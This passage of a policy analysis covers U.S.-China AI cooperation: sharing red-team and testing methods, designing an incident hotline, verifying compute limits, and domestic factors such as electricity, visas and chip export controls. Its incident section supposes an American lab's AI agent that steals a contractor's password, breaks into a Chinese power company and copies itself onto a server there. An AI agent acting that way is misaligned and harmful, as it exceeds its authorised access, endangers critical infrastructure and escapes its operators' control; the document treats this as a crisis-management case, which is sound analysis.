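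Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) summarises a RAND proposal from May 2026. The RAND author assumes that keeping options open for later engagement with China serves American interests, and suggests five lines of effort for doing so. The premise makes sense even for someone who expects nothing from the present talks, because if a disaster suddenly made both governments want a binding limit, they couldn't develop a way to verify it in a week.

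### Sharing how to test

Rivals could discuss how to test AI without telling each other what the tests find. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, applies this rule to several kinds of work. Officials could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that attacks a model's safeguards to find weaknesses, without revealing which attacks worked. They could compare ways of measuring whether AI helps people make a dangerous compound in a laboratory, including tests with harmless substitutes, but keep the exact biology to themselves. They could discuss filters that screen a model's answers, but not the model's inner workings.

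Christina Knight and Scott Singer think China currently has more to gain from this. They cite American government research in which common methods of bypassing safeguards worked 94 per cent of the time on DeepSeek's models and 8 per cent of the time on comparable American models. The tests covered DeepSeek models from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the gap is wide enough that even general advice could help.

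However, method and content are hard to separate. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a developer could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Research into how models work internally has also led, in a few cases, to more efficient designs, which help developers who are short of chips, as many in China are.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, compares the dangers of four kinds of joint work.

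| Joint work | More capable AI? | Exposed secrets? | Harm by a partner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | Rarely, though some methods could uncover unknown properties of a model | Possibly, if engineers or inspectors see how hardware works and how its owner protects it | A partner could plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Written protocols | Hardly, because they record what both sides already know | Little, if they stay general | A state could steer a standard in favour of its own companies |
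| Shared infrastructure | Possibly, because computers and software have many uses | Possibly, if it builds on national systems | A partner could misuse it or tamper with it |
| Methods for testing models | Possibly, if partners share ways of drawing out a model's best performance | Yes, for subjects such as hacking | Joint tests may require access to the models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification research and written protocols than on infrastructure and testing. Bessent expects the two governments to compare how they test advanced models, which is one of the harder areas. Tests for false or biased answers are safe enough to share, but they won't show whether a model could help someone attack a hospital. The tests that would show this also reveal the most to a rival. A common definition of an AI incident would be a better place to begin, because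 it is a written protocol.

Rivals shared a safety device during the Cold War. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked. The best AI safety measures to share would likewise be ones that can be described without revealing how the AI works. A procedure for quickly cancelling an agent's passwords and permissions comes close, because it works in much the same way however clever the agent is.

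### What unofficial contact has produced

American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety, though most American safety papers have no foreign authors. Open research also strengthens AI in both countries, as its critics fear. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI, and language models in both countries still use the idea.

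Track II talks, in which scholars and former officials meet without speaking for their governments, have lasted longer than any official dialogue on AI. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 14 rounds since October 2019, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* They have also issued three reports on AI terms, which matter because the two governments have yet to publish a definition of an incident. Members of both delegations have also written about how to govern military AI, including Melanie Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

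Short visits can test an idea before officials take it up. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April to discuss how humans could lose control of AI. Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent, presented a method from intelligence work in which analysts decide in advance which signs would precede a disaster, then watch for them. Those signs could serve as triggers for an incident channel. The three Americans came home convinced that there was a basis for structured talks, but they had gone to make that case, and they mention no Chinese commitment.

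No decision by either government can easily be traced to these contacts. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, an essay published at the University of California San Diego, describes the research ties as resilient but their effect on policy as limited. The ties do provide people who know both the subject and one another. Such people were missing from the Chinese side at the 2024 Geneva talks, where Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who were more concerned with chip controls and foreign policy.

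Knight and Singer would avoid a repeat of the mismatch at Geneva by inviting researchers who are close to government but outside it, such as those in the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose members include Tsinghua and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. Singer (2026) would also draw on companies' expertise, while keeping in mind that they have their own interests. Both accounts of Geneva that blame the mismatch are American, and Chinese officials may have thought chip controls were the proper subject.

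### How an incident channel could work

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua writes that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack as AI systems act more independently. An incident channel should reduce that danger, but the US and Chinese governments still have to settle when to send a message, who receives it, what it contains and how the other side can know it is genuine.

The rule for when one country must warn the other should depend on facts that an engineer can check quickly. It could require a warning when an AI agent has entered a computer system without permission, the system is in the other country or serves people there, and the developer can't be sure that it has stopped the agent. A vague trigger such as "a serious incident" would let a nervous official say nothing. The theft of a model with dangerous abilities could be another trigger. The rule would exclude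 ordinary software faults, and also spying, because neither government will report it. Each country would also need to make companies report such events to its government at once, so that it can warn the other country.

On each side, a duty officer should answer at any hour, with engineers to consult and a direct line to the people who defend the country's networks. Neither Bessent's Treasury nor He Lifeng's office does this work. CAISI could provide the American engineers, and China's cyberspace regulator could provide the Chinese ones. As Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues, support from leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action.

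The first message should be short and sent early. It would cover what happened and when, which systems the agent reached, whether any government agency was involved, what the sender is doing about it, and when the next message will come. Defenders need facts they can use, such as the addresses the agent connected from and the passwords it stole. The sender can leave out how the agent works. Rivals should also have a standard way to ask "Is this yours?", since the victim will often notice first.

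Each government can fairly easily verify that a message came from the other. Their teams can exchange digital keys in person, sign every message with them and send a test each day. Written messages are safer than calls now that software can imitate a voice. Proving that a message is true is much harder. The American side could announce that it will cut off an agent at exactly 14:30, and Chinese engineers could watch the connection end then. That would show that the Americans control the agent, but they could do the same if they had ordered an attack.

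### An American agent in a Chinese power company

Suppose the channel is working when an American laboratory's agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network during a badly run test.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 00:00 | The agent logs in with a password it stole from a contractor. |
| 03:00 | Chinese engineers notice it and trace the connection to an American data centre. Beijing asks through the channel whether it is American. |
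| 03:20 | The American duty officer promises an answer by 06:00 and contacts the leading AI companies. |
| 05:15 | The laboratory finds the agent's activity in its records and tells the government. |
| 05:30 | Washington replies that the agent is American, that no government agency ordered the intrusion and that the laboratory will cut the agent off at 06:00. It sends the stolen password and a list of the machines the agent reached. |
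| 06:00 | The connection ends. Chinese engineers change the password and check the machines. |
| Next day | Washington sends the records of what the agent did, without those that show how it works. |

How far this reassures Beijing depends on what a guilty government would have sent. Suppose Chinese officials begin 60 per cent sure that Washington ordered the intrusion. They think it would send a denial after 90 per cent of accidents, but also after 30 per cent of deliberate attacks, as a cover story. By Bayes' rule, a bare denial reduces their suspicion to

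(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 33 per cent.

Sending the password and the list of machines reduces suspicion much more, because an attacker who sent them would lose its access. If only 5 per cent of attackers would send them, and Washington would send them after 90 per cent of accidents, the probability that the incident was an attack falls to 8 per cent.

With the same numbers, a channel can also make things worse. If Washington sends no denial, Beijing's suspicion rises from 60 to 91 per cent, because it now expects an innocent government to speak up. But Washington might be silent only because the laboratory hadn't noticed anything. That is why the question at 03:00 matters, and why companies need to keep good records and answer quickly.

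The case becomes harder if the agent has copied itself onto a server in China. Washington can't switch off that copy, so it would have to tell Beijing how to find it, and perhaps reveal a software flaw that American spies were saving for their own use. If those spies were already inside the same power company, Chinese engineers might find them while looking for the agent, and Beijing would then have reason to doubt Washington's account of the accident, even though it was true.

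### When nobody answers

The best-known hotline opened between Washington and Moscow in August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It carried written messages, and each government supplied the other with keys to decode them. Operators tested it regularly. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Arab-Israeli war, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading towards the area to investigate. An AI incident channel would similarly let one side explain something alarming before the other misreads it.

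Washington's experience with Beijing has been worse. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach a senior Chinese official. The two countries had agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on safety at sea, but China suspended them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the line was working. The safety talks did not resume until April 2024.

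Beijing is wary of crisis lines partly because some Chinese strategists think they encourage American ships and aircraft to operate near China by making it safer. It could make the same complaint about an AI channel, since an easy way to apologise might make American laboratories careless. Beijing might be more willing to use the channel if the country sending each warning also had to explain, some weeks later, what its companies had changed.

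A government that wants to show anger will look for a visible contact to cut. Closing a line that engineers use every day for tests and small warnings would be a poor symbol, and both sides would lose something practical. The two governments could also agree to keep the line open even if they suspend the AI dialogue or the trade talks that include it. Neither could hold the other to that promise, but a government that stopped answering would miss warnings about its own power stations.

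### Limits that need checking

A limit on AI development needs more than a working hotline, because each side would want to know that the other was complying. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* explains why compliance is harder to check for AI than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't count algorithms or easily find out everything an algorithm can do. The same model can also serve both science and war, whereas a nuclear power station is fairly easy to tell from a bomb.

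Chips are easier to count than algorithms. Suppose the two countries agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations. A leading chip can do about 10¹⁵ a second, and developers might get 40 per cent of that in practice. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would reach the limit in

10²⁷ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 25 million seconds,

or about nine and a half months. A secret store of 5,000 chips would need 16 years. So inspectors wouldn't have to find every chip, as long as they found the large collections. But a count shows only what a country could do. It doesn't show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, and it misses chips that a company rents abroad. Better training methods would also let developers do more with each calculation, so the two governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

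Inspectors inside a data centre could confirm how many chips it has and how they are connected. With access to its records, they might also check a developer's claim about how much computing a model took. Bucknall and colleagues point out that checking such a claim reveals less than searching for unknown abilities. Even so, inspectors could learn how the owner protects the building and where its hardware is weak. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem by letting countries fly over one another's territory only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. An equivalent device might report how much computing a group of chips had done without revealing what they had computed. The technology is at an early stage and would have to withstand tampering by the host country. Inspecting a data centre also could not rule out that someone had already copied a finished model and taken it elsewhere.

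Employees know things that instruments can't measure, such as what a project is for and whether there is a second one that inspectors haven't seen. A whistleblower could expose a programme that chip counts had missed. But employees may be mistaken or lying, and a Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project to foreigners would face severe punishment. As AI does more of the research, fewer people may know enough to report anything.

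Each verification method has different weaknesses, so it helps to combine them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Some rely on security features inside chips or on devices attached to them, and others rely on people, including whistleblowers. A country trying to cheat would have to defeat several layers at once. But governments couldn't adopt the plan now, because parts of the technology still have to be built.

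Building verification devices together would help, because neither side will trust one that only the other designed. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to test their methods, which helped later arms control. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing AI verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find hidden flaws. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for periods of rapid progress. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked Washington to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

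Some American analysts distrust any such cooperation. NIPP (2026), a policy institute that emphasises deterrence, argues that China strongly prefers international arms control for AI while it builds up its armed forces for aims that conflict with American ones. If so, the United States has more reason to find out what it could verify before it signs anything. It can also reduce what it would lose if China cheated. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines restraint and assurance with resilience. If a country's hospitals and power stations can survive an AI attack, it can accept less certain verification that its rival is complying.

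### What would count as major military action?

No inspector could check the understanding that Bessent described in November, because nobody has defined its terms. If 50 drones each find and destroy a truck, that could count as one major military action or 50 minor ones. If a president approves a campaign on Monday and machines choose every target until Friday, the campaign would still satisfy one of Bessent's three versions, which requires only that a human be involved in launching it.

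The governments could define a major action by its target, for example any attack on the other country's territory, warships or satellites. They could define involvement by what an officer must do, such as approve each target with enough time and information to refuse.

Compliance with even a good definition would be hard to verify. The same drone can wait for approval or attack without it, depending on a software setting that a technician can change in seconds. The best evidence would be the record of who approved each strike, and each military keeps its own. But a definition would still be useful without inspections. Officers could train to follow it, and if a drone fired on a ship, the other side could ask which officer had approved the shot.

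## How much of the American lead is decided at home?

The American government can try to stay ahead of China in AI by strengthening the United States or by holding China back. Many analysts think it gains more from the first, because American policy affects much of what American developers need. They have a good case on electricity and skilled immigration, where the government's own policies are an obstacle. But governors, companies and foreign students also make many of the decisions. And in a simple calculation, doubling American compute adds no more to the lead than halving Chinese compute.

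### The argument

The consultancy American Global Strategies is the bluntest: "The AI race is America's to lose." It argues that success depends on whether American companies keep making breakthroughs and getting the world to use them, and that heavy-handed attempts to slow China will probably backfire. Chan made a milder case to Congress, proposing to keep controls on the most advanced chips but put "the bulk of our efforts" into American progress. *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, also accepts some limits on China but warns that they "alone will not suffice".

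The reasoning has three steps:

1. A lead in AI depends on electricity, chips, money, researchers and data, and on how widely people use the results.
2. American policy affects the American supply of these things much more than the Chinese supply.
3. Washington therefore adds more to the lead by improving conditions at home than by reacting to Beijing.

The third step doesn't follow from the other two. Private companies may already provide something so well that government help adds little, and even weak control over one of China's supplies could be valuable if China is very short of it. The consultancy also advises businesses, and it argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will have "a significant presence in the Chinese market", a conclusion that suits American companies hoping to sell chips there. Chan reaches a similar position without that claim.

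The kind of lead the United States wants also matters, because a country could do well at one kind and badly at others. Building the best models requires compute and researchers most of all. Leading in adoption requires cheap models and firms willing to change how they work. Leading in military use requires armed forces that can approve new software quickly and train people to use it.

John Villasenor, an engineering professor, argues in Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) that two countries only months apart are practically level, and that the rate of progress matters as much as the size of the gap. In 2017, he writes, nobody measured the American lead in months. If both countries keep developing at their present rates, he expects the United States to be trying to prove itself China's equal in 2036. This projection is doubtful for AI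 models. A follower can copy what the leader has shown to work, but it has less to copy as it draws level. Chinese models have not clearly gained on American ones, since in early 2026 they were about as far behind as they had been on average since 2023.

### Electricity

China's clearest advantage is in electricity. It ended 2025 with 3,890 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity, 16.1 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity* (2026). That is a gain of about 540 GW, and one GW is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The United States added 53 GW, its most since 2002, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

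| Capacity added | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50 GW | about 436 GW |
| 2025 | 53 GW | 540 to 550 GW |
| 2026, expected | 86 GW | about 400 GW |

The American figure for 2024 comes from EIA's *What's New for the Electric Power Annual 2024*. The Chinese one is calculated from the China Electricity Council's count of 550 GW of additions in 2025, up 26.2 per cent on 2024. That count appears in Webull's *China Telecommunication Union*, a rough translation of a report by the council, which is an industry body. The council's forecast for 2026 appears in Yicai's *China to Quicken Power Buildout in Second Half*.

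These numbers contradict Arbel and Tokson's claim that China added more capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has. Chan's claim that China took four years to build the equivalent of the American grid is more believable.

The American totals also include batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it, while China counts storage separately. If the 15 GW of batteries are left out of the American figure for 2025, China added about 14 times as much generating capacity as the United States that year. But much of China's new capacity stands idle at night or in calm weather. Wind and solar made up 47 per cent of Chinese capacity at the end of 2025 but produced only 22 per cent of the year's electricity, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026).

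Chinese electricity use grew by 5 per cent in 2025, to 10,368 terawatt-hours (TWh), according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). That increase of about 490 TWh was more than the 426 TWh that the International Energy Agency expects all American data centres to use in 2030.

China's abundant electricity hasn't put it ahead, because it lacks the chips to use that power. Dan Wang of Stanford's Hoover Institution writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that he used to think China was better placed for the long run, since it would have almost every other advantage if it ever solved its chip shortage. He has changed his mind over the past year, mainly because the gap in compute is still widening. American companies can buy the chips but may have to wait for power, so an extra gigawatt is worth more to them than to a Chinese company.

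The United States as a whole has enough electricity, though. The International Energy Agency expects American data centres to use more than twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024, which means at least 24 GW more around the clock, or about 4 GW added each year. The large solar plants that opened in 2025 could supply nearly 7 GW on average if they produced a quarter of their full output. But a data centre needs power in one place at all hours and competes with other customers for it, and new solar farms can't supply power until they are connected to the grid. Chan therefore recommends faster permits, more resources for handling connection requests, and help with the supply of transformers and long-distance lines.

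Federal policy has also slowed the supply of new power. Solar developers completed 27.2 GW in 2025, down from 30.8 GW the year before. PV Tech's *EIA*, a trade-press report, says that many blame the slowdown on the Trump administration's uncertain or hostile policy towards renewable energy. The administration wants more power for AI, but it is discouraging solar and batteries, which developers can build soonest. In the first half of 2026 developers finished 11.5 GW of large solar plants and 8.2 GW of batteries, but only three combined-cycle gas plants, which are efficient and can run all day, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *So much solar* (2026). Most of the planned gas plants are still several years away. Foley & Lardner, a law firm, cites official projections that fossil and nuclear capacity will shrink slightly by May 2027 while solar, wind and batteries add 83 GW.

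### The Texas pause

State governments can hold up data centres even when the federal government wants them built. Texas is one of the main places where companies want to build them. On 3 August 2026 its governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect to the grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, responded by pausing approvals to supply power to new data centres of 75 megawatts (0.075 GW) or more. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to halt their permits until ERCOT had finished. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that he wanted data centres, instead of households, to pay for the grid equipment they need, and wanted them to report their water use.

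National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* explains that only the permits had resumed, on 16 November, although a widely shared story that month claimed that Texas had lifted the freeze. By 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. ERCOT's reports were due on 10 December, and the state's utility regulators planned to discuss them a week later.

The pause affects fewer projects than the headlines suggested. In August the queue held more than 1,800 requests for 474 GW, about five times the highest demand the Texas grid has met. Companies will never build most of that. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it provisionally put 204 projects requesting 66 GW in its top group and excluded 373 projects requesting 302 GW. The audit could even help serious developers if it removes speculative requests from the queue.

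But Texas may soon become stricter. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office in January, has promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until legislators write tougher rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Residents complain about noise, water use, pollution and electricity bills. American Global Strategies blames slow permitting mainly on outdated procedure, but that is only part of the problem. Abbott, a Republican who had welcomed the industry, imposed the Texas delays himself, and Hinojosa won office promising more. Faster federal permits won't prevent such delays unless the people living near data centres get a better deal.

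### Money and data centres

American companies need less government help with money than with electricity. Financial Express' *The battle for AI hegemony*, an opinion column, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which puts private American investment in AI at $286 billion in 2025, 23 times the Chinese figure. That ratio probably overstates the gap. It implies about $12 billion of investment in China, less than Alibaba alone plans to spend per year, so the index must leave out much of what large companies spend from their own funds. Comparing the big companies' budgets is a better guide, and gives a ratio closer to nine to one.

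Public funding is much more evenly matched, at least in chipmaking. The United States committed $52 billion to domestic chip factories in 2022, and China followed with a $47.5 billion fund in 2024. Most of the American advantage in capital therefore comes from private investors. Wang thinks this is partly because American founders trust the law to protect their wealth, while Chinese founders remember how Beijing turned on Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2020. Washington could easily damage that trust but would struggle to strengthen it much.

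American Global Strategies recommends lower taxes and lighter antitrust rules. These might attract more investment, but data centres can't run without electricity. As long as power is the bottleneck, extra capital may mostly raise the price of sites, turbines and transformers.

Money for data centres also depends on adoption, because investors will want a return. If businesses that buy AI don't earn more from it, the money could dry up within a year or two, which would hurt the American lead in compute more than almost any Chinese decision would.

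### Foreign researchers

Villasenor considers foreign talent the "single most important" way to keep the United States ahead in technology. About two-thirds of Silicon Valley's technology workers come from abroad, and about half of its start-ups have at least one immigrant founder. China educates roughly half of the world's AI researchers, according to Graylin. Many have moved to the United States for better pay, more compute and talented colleagues. The United States benefits from Chinese universities as long as their graduates want to come and the US government lets them in.

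Fewer foreign AI researchers seem to be coming to the United States or staying there. Financial Express, citing the AI Index, reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the country has fallen 89 per cent since 2017. Villasenor says he gets far fewer enquiries from foreign students than he used to, though he admits this is only an anecdote. He also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that more China-born engineers are leaving American companies for jobs in China. In *America is still beating China in the AI race*, published on Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith warns that the Trump administration could squander the lead by driving Chinese AI researchers out.

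Visa rules are one of the few things here that a president can change quickly. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, for an initial period of one year, on many new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled foreign workers. But arrivals began falling long before the fee, so American rules can't be the whole explanation. Chinese companies now pay well and do interesting work. The 89 per cent figure also refers only to scholars arriving each year, and the total number working in the country changes much more slowly.

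When a researcher moves from the United States to China, the American total falls and the Chinese total rises. Suppose each country has 100 equally good researchers. If ten American researchers retire, the United States has 10 per cent fewer than China. If those ten move to China instead, the United States has 90 and China has 110, a gap of 18 per cent. Visa policy, usually counted as domestic policy, therefore also affects how strong China becomes.

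The main objection is security, since a researcher who returns to China may take valuable knowledge along, and a few may spy. That is a good reason to check carefully who can see a frontier company's secrets, but a weaker reason to turn away students, most of whom will never see them. Timing is a stronger reason for doubt. A student who goes elsewhere in 2026 might have led a research team in the 2030s, but by then AI may do much of the research. People who expect that to happen soon have reason to worry less about student visas and more about electricity supply.

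### Public research and data

Federal research money takes even longer to have an effect. Villasenor notes that China now spends as much on research and development as the United States, and that recent cuts to university grants threaten an American strength. The White House proposed cutting the 2026 budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American computer science, by more than half, but Congress refused most of the cut.

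Chan thinks universities are especially short of compute. Companies have become more secretive about their best research, and academics can't afford the equipment to do similar work. He wants a much larger public computing programme for long-term research with no immediate commercial use.

This would be good for AI research, but it might not widen the American lead, because academics publish their results and Chinese companies can read them as easily as American ones. The country mainly keeps the people who learned by doing the work, provided they are able and willing to stay. If the government funds doctoral students and then makes it hard for them to stay, it is paying to train people who may go on to work for its competitors.

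Data is another possible weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* argues that, besides possible advantages in energy and talent, China may have an edge in data because its developers face looser laws and the state collects so much through surveillance. American Global Strategies fears that stricter copyright rules in the United States would add to China's advantage. How much the extra data helps depends on the model. Street-camera footage is valuable for recognising faces but of little use to a model that writes software.

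### Who uses AI more?

The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* cites an MIT report in which 95 per cent of American AI deployments had no measurable effect on profit or loss. The finding dates from 2025, and a tool can save workers time long before it changes a company's accounts. Still, it suggests that companies need more than access to the world's best models to make money from AI.

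China is ahead in factories. It installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, and nearly nine times as many as the United States. It also has about 105 million manufacturing workers to America's 13 million, which gives it more places to try out machines and learn from mistakes. The United States is ahead in services such as health care and transport, according to Financial Express. In a Stanford survey that Wang cites, 84 per cent of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than twice the American share. Some people in China may hesitate to criticise a government priority, but that doesn't easily explain such a large gap. Americans' greater wariness is also visible in Texas, where opposition to data centres won votes.

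A country doesn't need the best models to benefit from AI. Chan reports that Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it is fast and cheap. This helps an American company and probably its customers, though it is also a success for a Chinese developer. Washington would prefer such companies to build on American models, and Chan suggests paying American developers to release more open ones.

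The government has more direct control over its own use of AI. The R Street Institute wants federal agencies to adopt it faster, for their own sake and as an example to others. In the armed forces, slow approval of new models can cancel out the entire American lead. Graylin believes Chinese agencies face far fewer delays, partly because the Chinese government reviews models before their public release. Outsiders know much less about how well China's armed forces use the models they get.

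### Invention or diffusion?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has given the most developed argument that adoption matters more than invention. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity, which have many uses and keep improving. Ding thinks the rise of a great power depends on how widely it spreads such a technology through its whole economy, a process that takes decades, while many historians attribute it to dominance of a new industry. Countries that spread technology well have many ordinary engineers, not just a few brilliant inventors, and close links between the people who develop a technology and the firms that could use it.

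He tests this on three industrial revolutions:

- **Britain, from about 1780 to 1840.** France had excellent scientists. Britain had more mechanics who could build, install and repair iron machinery, so machines spread through more of its industries.
- **The United States, from about 1870 to 1914.** Germany led in chemicals and scientific education. American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, with help from new engineering colleges and common standards for things like screws.
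- **The United States and Japan, from about 1960 to 2000.** Japan did so well in consumer electronics and memory chips that many people expected it to overtake the United States. But American firms adopted computers more widely, and American universities trained more people to program them.

Ding also compares countries statistically and finds that those with better training in software engineering tended to adopt computers more widely.

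Three cases are too few to rule out other explanations, such as the huge market and plentiful coal and land that the United States had in 1900, or Japan's financial crash in the 1990s. AI may also spread faster than earlier technologies. A factory that changed from steam to electricity had to replace its machines, while a firm can subscribe to an AI model in an afternoon. But the firm still has to change how its staff work, which may be why so many early AI projects brought in no profit.

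AI could also weaken the link between skills and diffusion. If a model can install software, fix faults and teach workers to use it, a country with few engineers might catch up quickly. And Ding's theory is about economic power over decades, so it gives little guidance on whether a country could use a few months' lead in hacking to disable its rival's networks, which would require no change in the rest of the economy.

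People who agree that diffusion matters still disagree about which country it favours. Graylin thinks it favours China, which puts "good enough" models to work on a huge scale. Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, and that measures such as patents make it look stronger than it is. Graylin's evidence is mostly about robots, downloads and chatbot users, while Ding looks more at whether ordinary firms across the country use a technology productively. China probably leads in using AI in factories and the United States in offices, so which country benefits more may depend on where AI raises output most.

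If Ding is right, the United States should put less effort into staying six months ahead and more into training ordinary technicians and managers. American adoption would then be the most important part of the argument that the lead is decided at home, and China could do almost nothing to prevent it.

### What is extra compute worth?

For the lead in models, a rough calculation can compare action at home with action against China. Effective compute is processing power adjusted for better methods, so a method that halves the computing needed for a task counts as a doubling. Assume that each country's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, fivefold from hardware and spending and threefold from better methods. If the United States has *R* times as much as China, then China reaches today's American level after

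ln *R* / ln 15 years.

With both countries growing 15-fold a year, a tenfold advantage is worth ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about ten months. A doubling is worth only ln 2 / ln 15 = 0.26 years, or about three months, because China makes up a factor of two in that time.

| Change | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|
| American compute doubles | 3 months longer |
| Chinese compute halves | 3 months longer |
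| Chinese compute doubles | 3 months shorter |
| American compute is 10 per cent lower than planned | 2 weeks shorter |
| American hardware grows fourfold a year instead of fivefold, for three years | about 3 months shorter |

The first two rows are equal because only the ratio matters. The last two show how much the power shortage could affect the lead. A delay in Texas that kept American compute 10 per cent below plan would shorten the lead by about two weeks, but slower building across the country would shorten it further each year it lasted.

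The formula also gives the compute ratio for a given lag. A lag of four months implies that the leader has only about 2.5 times as much effective compute, and a lag of five to eight months, the best estimate for Chinese models, implies three to six times as much. Counts of hardware give higher ratios. Wang puts the American advantage at seven to one, which should produce a lead of nearly nine months, and 80,000 Hours estimates 16 to one, which should produce a lead of a year.

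Either the counts are too high or some of the American advantage is not adding to the lead. Chinese developers learn from American models, rent chips abroad and have had to become very efficient. American companies may also use more of their chips to serve customers. If a sevenfold or 16-fold advantage produces a lead of about six and a half months, each doubling has added only about two months.

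The calculation assumes that a model's abilities depend only on effective compute, that both countries use the same share of it to develop their best models, and that better methods reach both at the same speed. It also assumes that the growth rate stays the same. If shortages of money or power cut growth in both countries to fivefold a year, a doubling would be worth five months instead of three, so the American advantage in chips would last longer.

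Doubling American compute and halving Chinese compute add equally to the lead, so the choice between them depends on cost, durability and side effects. Action against China seems cheaper. If the United States has seven units of compute and China has one, doubling the American total takes seven more units, while halving the Chinese total removes only half a unit. But American companies would pay for most of the new chips themselves, and would gain customers and research from them. Halving China's compute brings no such benefit, and American chipmakers lose sales.

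Neither gain is permanent. China can build more data centres in response to American ones, and it can replace the chips it loses if its own factories improve. The side effects also differ, since more American data centres strain local grids and faster development brings dangerous abilities sooner. Restricting chips might make Chinese companies depend more on copying American models, and Beijing could retaliate.

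The United States could make some gains at home without more chips. If its armed forces could approve a new model in six months instead of 12, they would get better models six months sooner, the same gain as if American compute had almost quadrupled. Some of those 12 months are spent finding dangerous faults, so the armed forces would have to save the time on other parts of the approval process.

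## How far do limits on China, and China's own actions, change the lead?

If Chinese companies could buy all the chips they wanted, the United States could lose much of its lead even after fixing its power lines and visa rules. China has the electricity and engineers to build frontier models. It mainly lacks chips, partly because Washington restricts their sale. Chinese companies can also narrow the gap by copying American models, and Beijing can withhold minerals that American manufacturers need. These are the best arguments against treating the lead as a matter of domestic policy.

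### How the controls work

Export controls require a company to get a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, before it sends a listed chip or machine to a restricted buyer. Officials refuse almost every application under a "presumption of denial" but can approve many under "case-by-case review." The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they apply to TSMC in Taiwan.

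BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. BIS also looks at performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, so that sellers can't avoid the rules by offering several small chips instead of a large one.

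Washington has repeatedly revised the controls, often to close gaps that companies had found. The first rules restricted chips partly by how quickly they exchanged data with each other, so Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, for Chinese customers. In October 2023 BIS switched to performance density and required licences for exports to more countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Chinese companies then rented chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips.

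| Date | What Washington changed | What Chinese companies could still do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted powerful chips with fast links, and tools for making advanced chips | Buy the H800 |
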